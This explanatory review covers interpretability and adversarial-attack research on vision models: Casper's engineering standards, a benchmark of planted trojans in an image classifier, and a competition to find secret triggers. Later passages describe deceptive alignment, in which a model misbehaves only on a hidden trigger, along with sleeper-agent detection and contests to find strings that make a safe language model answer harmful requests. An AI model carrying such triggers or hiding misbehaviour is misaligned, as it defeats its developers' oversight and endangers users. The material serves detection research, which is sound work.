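Later methods have automated more of the work, usually with language models and better image generators. An early example, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), studies CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Its method uses CLIP's neurons to find unrelated objects that push an image towards a wrong class, then has a generator draw the true class together with those objects. When the goal was to make CLIP mistake ships for trucks, the method produced 5.7 successful images on average, and the baselines produced none.

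The closest successor to SNAFUE is probably *DASH*, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025). They attack vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and look for pictures that make a model claim to see an object that isn't there. They optimize a generated image to reduce

L = −log p("Yes") − log(1 − p_det)

where p("Yes") is the model's probability of answering yes to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and p_det is a separate detector's confidence that there is a leopard. The second term has much the same job as Casper et al.'s disguise terms, since it keeps the optimization from simply drawing a leopard. They then retrieve similar real photographs from a collection of billions and keep those that also fool the model.

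Across three models and 380 kinds of object, Augustin and colleagues found more than 950,000 such images in over 19,000 clusters, including a cluster of beads that a model mistook for leopards. To make the sort of comparison that SNAFUE lacked, they had a language model write 50 descriptions of misleading scenes for each object, then searched for photographs using either the descriptions or images optimized from them. For PaliGemma, searching with the descriptions found 99,300 images, and searching with the optimized images found 221,700. So optimizing against the model finds mistakes that a well-informed guess would miss. However, these are whole photographs with nothing pasted in.

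*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) automates the reasoning behind the paste test. Its agent, built on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5, proposes a visual attribute that a vision model might rely on and tests it by generating and editing images. The agent then makes two new sets of images, one that the vision model should score high if the explanation is right and one that it should score low. If the two sets get similar scores, the agent starts again. It found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, a failure similar to the kind that Casper et al. were looking for with their clothing classes.

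Li and colleagues also built artificial models with known dependencies. When a model needed two attributes, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Li et al. tested only five models of each kind. The agent also did worse on dependencies that run against common associations, and Li et al. suspect that biases in its language model limit the hypotheses it considers. An optimizer like Casper et al.'s doesn't need a hypothesis about the traffic light before it starts.

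*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use the network's weights, gradients or training data. A language model writes a prompt, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier returns its confidence in the chosen class. The language model then rewrites the prompt based on whether the confidence is rising and how far it still has to rise. The final output is a list of words describing what the classifier associates with the class. Carnemolla and colleagues report results competitive with those of methods that use the weights.

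Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search inside the network instead. They train a second model to break a vision transformer's computation into simpler concepts, then look for concepts that strongly influence a class but are rarely active in pictures of it. They found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", but these are their only examples, and earlier work had already found both. A person also still has to work out what each concept means. In a separate test with bird photographs, switching off concepts tied to the background raised accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land from 48% to 71%, which is good evidence that the network had been using those concepts.

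*SPELUNKA*, by Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), needs no optimization at all. It audits models that rank images by how well they match a text query. A captioning model describes every image, and the method compares how often each thing appears among the top-ranked images and in the whole set:

Δ = p_top − p_all

A positive Δ for "smiling" under the query "good" means that the model ranks smiling faces higher for that query, as they found for one model. The captioner makes mistakes, but if it mentions a thing with probability α when it is present and β when it is absent, the expected measured difference is (α − β) times the true one. The sign is therefore right on average whenever α is greater than β. This assumes the same error rates among the top-ranked images as among the rest, and the assumption would fail if the captioner detected smiles more easily in the kind of picture the model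 ranks highly.

When Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 associations kept their sign. They leave it to people to decide which associations are harmful. Because SPELUNKA compares frequencies without changing any image, it can't show whether the ranking rises because of the smile itself or something that tends to come with it.

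## Finding planted faults, and Casper's case for interpretability as engineering

Copy/paste attacks can confirm that a suspected fault is real, but they can't show how many faults a method has missed, because nobody has a full list of an ordinary network's faults. In 2023 Casper and several co-authors avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. The experiment came from a wider complaint about interpretability research.

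### Judging an interpretation by its use

Casper was a lead author of *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 300 works, mostly on the inner workings of neural networks. He and his coauthors call the state of the field "largely unproductive", partly because researchers keep mistaking hypotheses for conclusions.

Suppose a researcher synthesizes an image that strongly activates one neuron, and the image looks like a dog. It's only a guess that the neuron detects dogs. If the neuron also responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, that is weak evidence for the guess, but the network might hardly use the neuron to recognize dogs. It would be much better evidence if switching the neuron off made the network worse at recognizing dogs in particular.

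Räuker and colleagues also object to cherry-picking, because if researchers publish only the cases a method explains well, the field will drift towards methods that explain easy things. Räuker and colleagues want tests on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and they recommend measuring how well a tool helps people find planted flaws.

Casper developed the argument in a series of forum posts that he began in February 2023, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (EIS). He thinks a tool should help people do at least one of these things, and do it competitively with simpler methods:

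- predict how a network will handle new inputs
- control what the network does by editing it
- replace the network with a simpler system that does the same job

To show how rarely researchers test for any of this, Casper looked up every NeurIPS 2021 paper with "interpretability" in its title. There were four, and in his view none tied its evaluation to anything of practical value. Four papers are a small sample of a field with thousands. He also criticizes one of his own earlier papers for the same failing.

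The feature-level paper passes the prediction test because Casper and colleagues correctly predicted the traffic light's effect. They did not use what they had learned to edit or replace the network. They also did badly on the survey's standard for cherry-picking, because they showed only a handful of attacks and only the most successful images for each.

### Are adversarial examples features or bugs?

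In a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Casper said that the study of adversaries and the study of interpretability are "inextricably connected". Networks that resist adversarial examples tend to be easier to interpret, and vice versa. People can use interpretability tools to design adversaries, as Mu and Andreas did, or study adversaries to interpret a network, as in the 2022 paper.

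Casper also connects the two fields through deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but would misbehave if it encountered a certain trigger. His example of a trigger is the factors of a number too large for the developers to factor. The developers could never include this trigger in training, so he argues that they need methods that work on the model's internals.

One such method is latent adversarial training. Casper et al.'s 2022 attack changes the latents of an image generator, whereas this method changes the latents of the very network that the developers want to protect. In its basic form, the training solves

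min over θ of E { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L[g(f(x) + δ), y] }

f is the network's early layers, g is the rest, θ is all their weights, x is an input, y is the output the developers want, and L is the loss. The inner step finds the small change δ to the latents that most increases the loss, and the outer step trains the network to keep the loss low despite that change. The hope is that some δ will set off the bad behaviour even though nobody has found its trigger. In early 2023 Casper knew of no test of the method on a problem resembling deception, and said he planned to work on it. By October 2024 he was using the method as a baseline, and noted that a newer kind of adversarial training, based on findings about how models refuse requests, had not outperformed it.

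The connection between the fields also depends on whether pixel-level adversaries are accidents of training (bugs) or exploit patterns that help to classify images (features). Casper described to Filan an experiment from the 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The experimenters perturbed images so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the class the network had given it. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on these images could classify ordinary images surprisingly well, so the perturbations must have contained useful patterns.

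Casper takes this as strong evidence for features. Nakkiran showed in 2019 that true bugs also exist, by making perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained the same way. But these don't seem to arise by default, since Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to get them.

Casper's readers disputed his treatment of superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that small networks with more superposition were easier to attack, which might make adversarial examples a side effect of compression. Casper objected to their measure of superposition, ‖W‖²/m, where W is a layer's weights and m is its number of neurons. Multiplying W by a constant c multiplies the measure by c², but in many classifiers it doesn't change the ranking of the classes. A reader pointed out that Elhage et al.'s networks had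 to reproduce their own input, using the same weights to compress and reconstruct it. Rescaling W would ruin the output, so the objection fails for these networks, and Casper thanked the reader for the clarification.

Casper had also cited a finding that deep, narrow networks resist attack better than shallow, wide ones. He thought the superposition account predicted the opposite, because narrow layers must hold more information per neuron. A commenter replied that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition. Casper answered that he was considering each layer separately. They didn't settle the question, and the answer seems to depend on whether superposition is a property of a layer or of a whole network.

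If Casper is right, networks rely partly on useful patterns that people can't describe, and a search for describable features will miss any faults that involve those patterns. The generator narrows the search further. Casper told Filan that a generator trained on a dataset might not be much better than the dataset itself for finding unusual triggers.

### Twelve planted faults

For their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues finetuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet after altering or relabelling a small share of the images. The network learned 12 trojans, four of each type:

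| Type | Trigger | Example | Success rate on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole image | Piggy bank with a jelly-bean texture → "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one source class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan". To keep the network from reacting to the star alone, Casper et al. also added it to pictures of other things without changing their labels. The finetuning lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

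The natural-feature trojans are the most realistic, because a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs learns to associate forks with food much as this one learned to associate them with cicadas.

Casper et al. first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's output. They gave the tools images that contained a patch trigger, though an investigator normally wouldn't have such images. Most of the tools still struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the patch.

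The main experiment compared nine feature-synthesis methods, which don't need an image of the trigger. Seven came from earlier work, including Brown et al.'s pixel-level patches and the 2022 feature-level adversaries. The other two were SNAFUE and a version of the feature-level method that finetunes the generator to produce any number of different patches. For each trojan, Casper et al. made 100 pictures with each method, kept the 10 with the best loss, and asked people to pick the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine, for 1,000 participants in total.

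Of the earlier methods, feature-level adversaries did best on average. But no single method, old or new, led people to the right answer more than 49% of the time, when guessing would give 12.5%. If everyone who failed to recognize the trigger guessed at random, the share k who did recognize it satisfies

k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

so k is about 0.42. Even with the best method, then, more than half of the answers were probably guesses.

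The best methods also included SNAFUE, the finetuned generator, and a form of feature visualization that maximizes the network's output for the target class. The last of these is the same kind of method as class impressions, so its success complicates the 2022 comparison with them. People who saw all nine sets of pictures did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods reliably helped people find the style trojans.

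With 100 people per question, the standard error of each result is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. Using only 12 trojans is a bigger source of uncertainty, since a different 12 could have changed the ranking.

Filan asked why anyone should expect such methods to work. Suppose a network has learned that both dogs and a certain grinning face count as "dog". The obvious way to synthesize a "dog" is to draw a dog, so the face may never appear. Casper agreed that a search can easily miss the trigger. He said the better methods tend to have better built-in assumptions about what features look like, but that these assumptions also limit what the methods can find.

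### The 2024 competition

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe other teams' attempts to do better. The organizers at MIT CSAIL offered $4,000 for beating the 49% record, and $1,000 for identifying each of four more natural-feature trojans in the network, whose triggers were secret. Contestants had to name these triggers without a list of options, which made this a harder test than the survey.

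Yun and colleagues set the new record by finetuning a BigGAN generator, as in the 2023 version of the feature-level method. They also penalized patches that looked like the target class, as the disguise terms in the 2022 paper do. This directly addresses Filan's problem, because a patch penalized for looking like a dog is more likely to show the grinning face. Tagade and Rumbelow ran into the same problem. When they maximized the output for a class, its ordinary features tended to hide the trojan, and changing the objective only partly helped.

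These were the guesses for the secret trojans, with the correct trigger under each target class:

| Team | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct trigger* | *Spoon* | *Carrot* | *Chair* | *Potted plant* |
| Yun et al. | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore et al. | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
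| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen, using SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Two of SNAFUE's three misses look like ordinary associations. Barrels resemble drums, and boxing gloves often appear near punching bags. The network may well have learned these associations from ImageNet, in which case SNAFUE found a real association instead of the planted fault.

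Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, uses words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to turn any word into a direction v in the classifier's latents. The classifier's sensitivity to the word is v · ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the class output with respect to those latents. Nicolson computed this for a list of words in the trojaned network and in an ordinary ImageNet network, and ranked the words by the difference. "Carrot" ranks high for the class "drum" if only the trojaned network's drum output is sensitive to carrots.

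Yun et al. also used differences between the trojaned network's predictions and a clean network's. So both teams that found all four triggers had a clean network for comparison, which a person looking for an unknown fault may lack. One is often available when someone has finetuned a public model and the original still exists. But if a developer trains two networks on the same biased photographs, both will probably learn the bias, and comparing them won't reveal it.

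According to Casper and colleagues, methods now exist that can help people find every patch and natural-feature trojan in the benchmark, but style trojans are still hard to find. It is less clear how far this success extends to real faults, because planting a trojan tends to create a strong link between trigger and output, which may make it easier to find than a fault the network learned by itself. Two teams found all the secret triggers even though these worked on only 18% to 40% of images, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the contestants knew that there was a fault to find and that its trigger was a natural object.

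### The case for basic understanding

Filan suggested to Casper that a general theory of what networks learn from their data might be worth more than tools for inspecting one network at a time. Casper didn't rule this out, but he replied that powerful AI might arrive soon, that most interpretability researchers in AI safety already work on basic understanding, and that practical tests give a clearer signal of progress. He also said that deep learning has advanced more through experiments than through theory.

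Some of Casper's readers thought that this standard could penalize good long-term plans. Researchers may need to understand superposition, for instance, before they can trace what large language models compute, and their work could look useless until then. One commenter added that such a plan should be clear enough for outsiders to judge whether it is on track. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from December 2023, even a participant who thought current work was far from useful granted that a field can become useful gradually. ("Mechanistic" interpretability tries to work out the algorithm a network has learned.)

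Casper had also set these researchers a challenge. He published two small networks and asked for the rules he had used to label their training data. Two researchers solved both. One of the networks sorted handwritten digits into two classes, and Casper had supplied a picture of a "1" as a hint. They found that the rule depended on

s = Σ xᵢ(tᵢ − 0.5)

where xᵢ is a pixel of the input and tᵢ is the same pixel of the hint. The score s is high for images that resemble the "1" and low for images that resemble its negative. Images with s between −17,305 and −7,762 belong to class 0, and all others to class 1. This rule gave the same label as the network 96.2% of the time.

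They also explained how the network does it. In its 200-neuron layer, 48 neurons detect the "1", 31 detect its negative, and 121 do nothing useful. To test this explanation, they replaced each neuron's activation with one from another image that should have had the same effect, and about 93–94% of the labels stayed the same. Casper confirmed the solution.

This solution meets Casper's third standard, replacing a network with something simpler, and the solvers did not choose a network that suited their methods. Casper had said that such a solution would be the first of its kind. However, it is weak evidence about large networks, and the hint was half of the answer.

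Christopher Potts of Stanford disagrees with the sceptics. In 2024, he argued to Casper that representation finetuning, which adapts a language model by changing its latents, is already a useful product of interpretability research. The technique drew on experiments that swap latents between inputs to find out what the latents do. Casper found the point useful but not convincing, because the research had mostly inspired the method and had not supplied specific facts about a network's mechanisms. That seems a demanding condition, since engineers in other fields often benefit from science indirectly. In his notes to the song *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts also complains that interpretability researchers worry too much about their methods and minor setbacks.

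### Casper's later posts and the practical turn

By 2024, much of the debate was about sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's latents into many features, few of which are active at once. In May, Casper made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on them would do, and gave each a probability p. He scored the paper in *EIS XIII* (2024), adding 1 − p points for each thing it did and subtracting p for each thing it didn't. The paper did three of the ten and scored −0.74. His probabilities summed to 3.74, so he had expected it to do 3.74 of them on average.

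That is a fairly small shortfall, but Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed and wondered whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work. His stronger criticism was that Anthropic had neither compared its method with other ways of changing a model's behaviour nor started from a list of changes chosen in advance. Readers replied that it was valuable to learn that the method works on a large model at all. They also blamed the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, not Anthropic, for telling governments that interpretability had been solved, and Casper accepted most of this point.

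He was more hopeful by October 2024. He now sorted interpretability research into five levels:

1. asserting an interpretation
2. confirming a simple prediction
3. doing a useful kind of task in a toy or cherry-picked setting
4. beating other methods at a useful task
5. making AI safer on balance

Casper thought that one study had barely reached level 4, the 2023 work in which Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. The copy/paste attacks in the 2022 paper would probably be level 3 on this scale. Casper expected more work to reach level 4 soon, and had begun to worry that useful tools might also help companies build more capable AI. His next post is titled "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability", so he apparently thought that someone had since provided one.

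Others were moving in a similar direction. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. He saw the field as one useful tool among many, with a "high chance of medium big deal". *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* contrasts this kind of "pragmatic" approach with an "ambitious" one that aims for fuller explanations, and proposes training AI assistants to do the interpreting. The practical turn did not start with the feature-level paper, since Casper himself cites calls for useful interpretability going back to 2016.

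Researchers have also planted faults in language models. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* describes a contest in which teams had to recover the triggers of hundreds of trojans in Pythia, a family of language models. *Competition Report* (2024) covers a contest at SaTML 2024 in which teams looked for secret strings that make a normally safe model answer harmful requests. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites Casper et al.'s benchmark and their image competition, alongside work on detecting "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.

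Unlike the forks and carrots in the image benchmark, a text trigger can be a secret string that means nothing to a person. An automated search that recovers the string has found the fault, but people may learn nothing from it about what else the model will get wrong.
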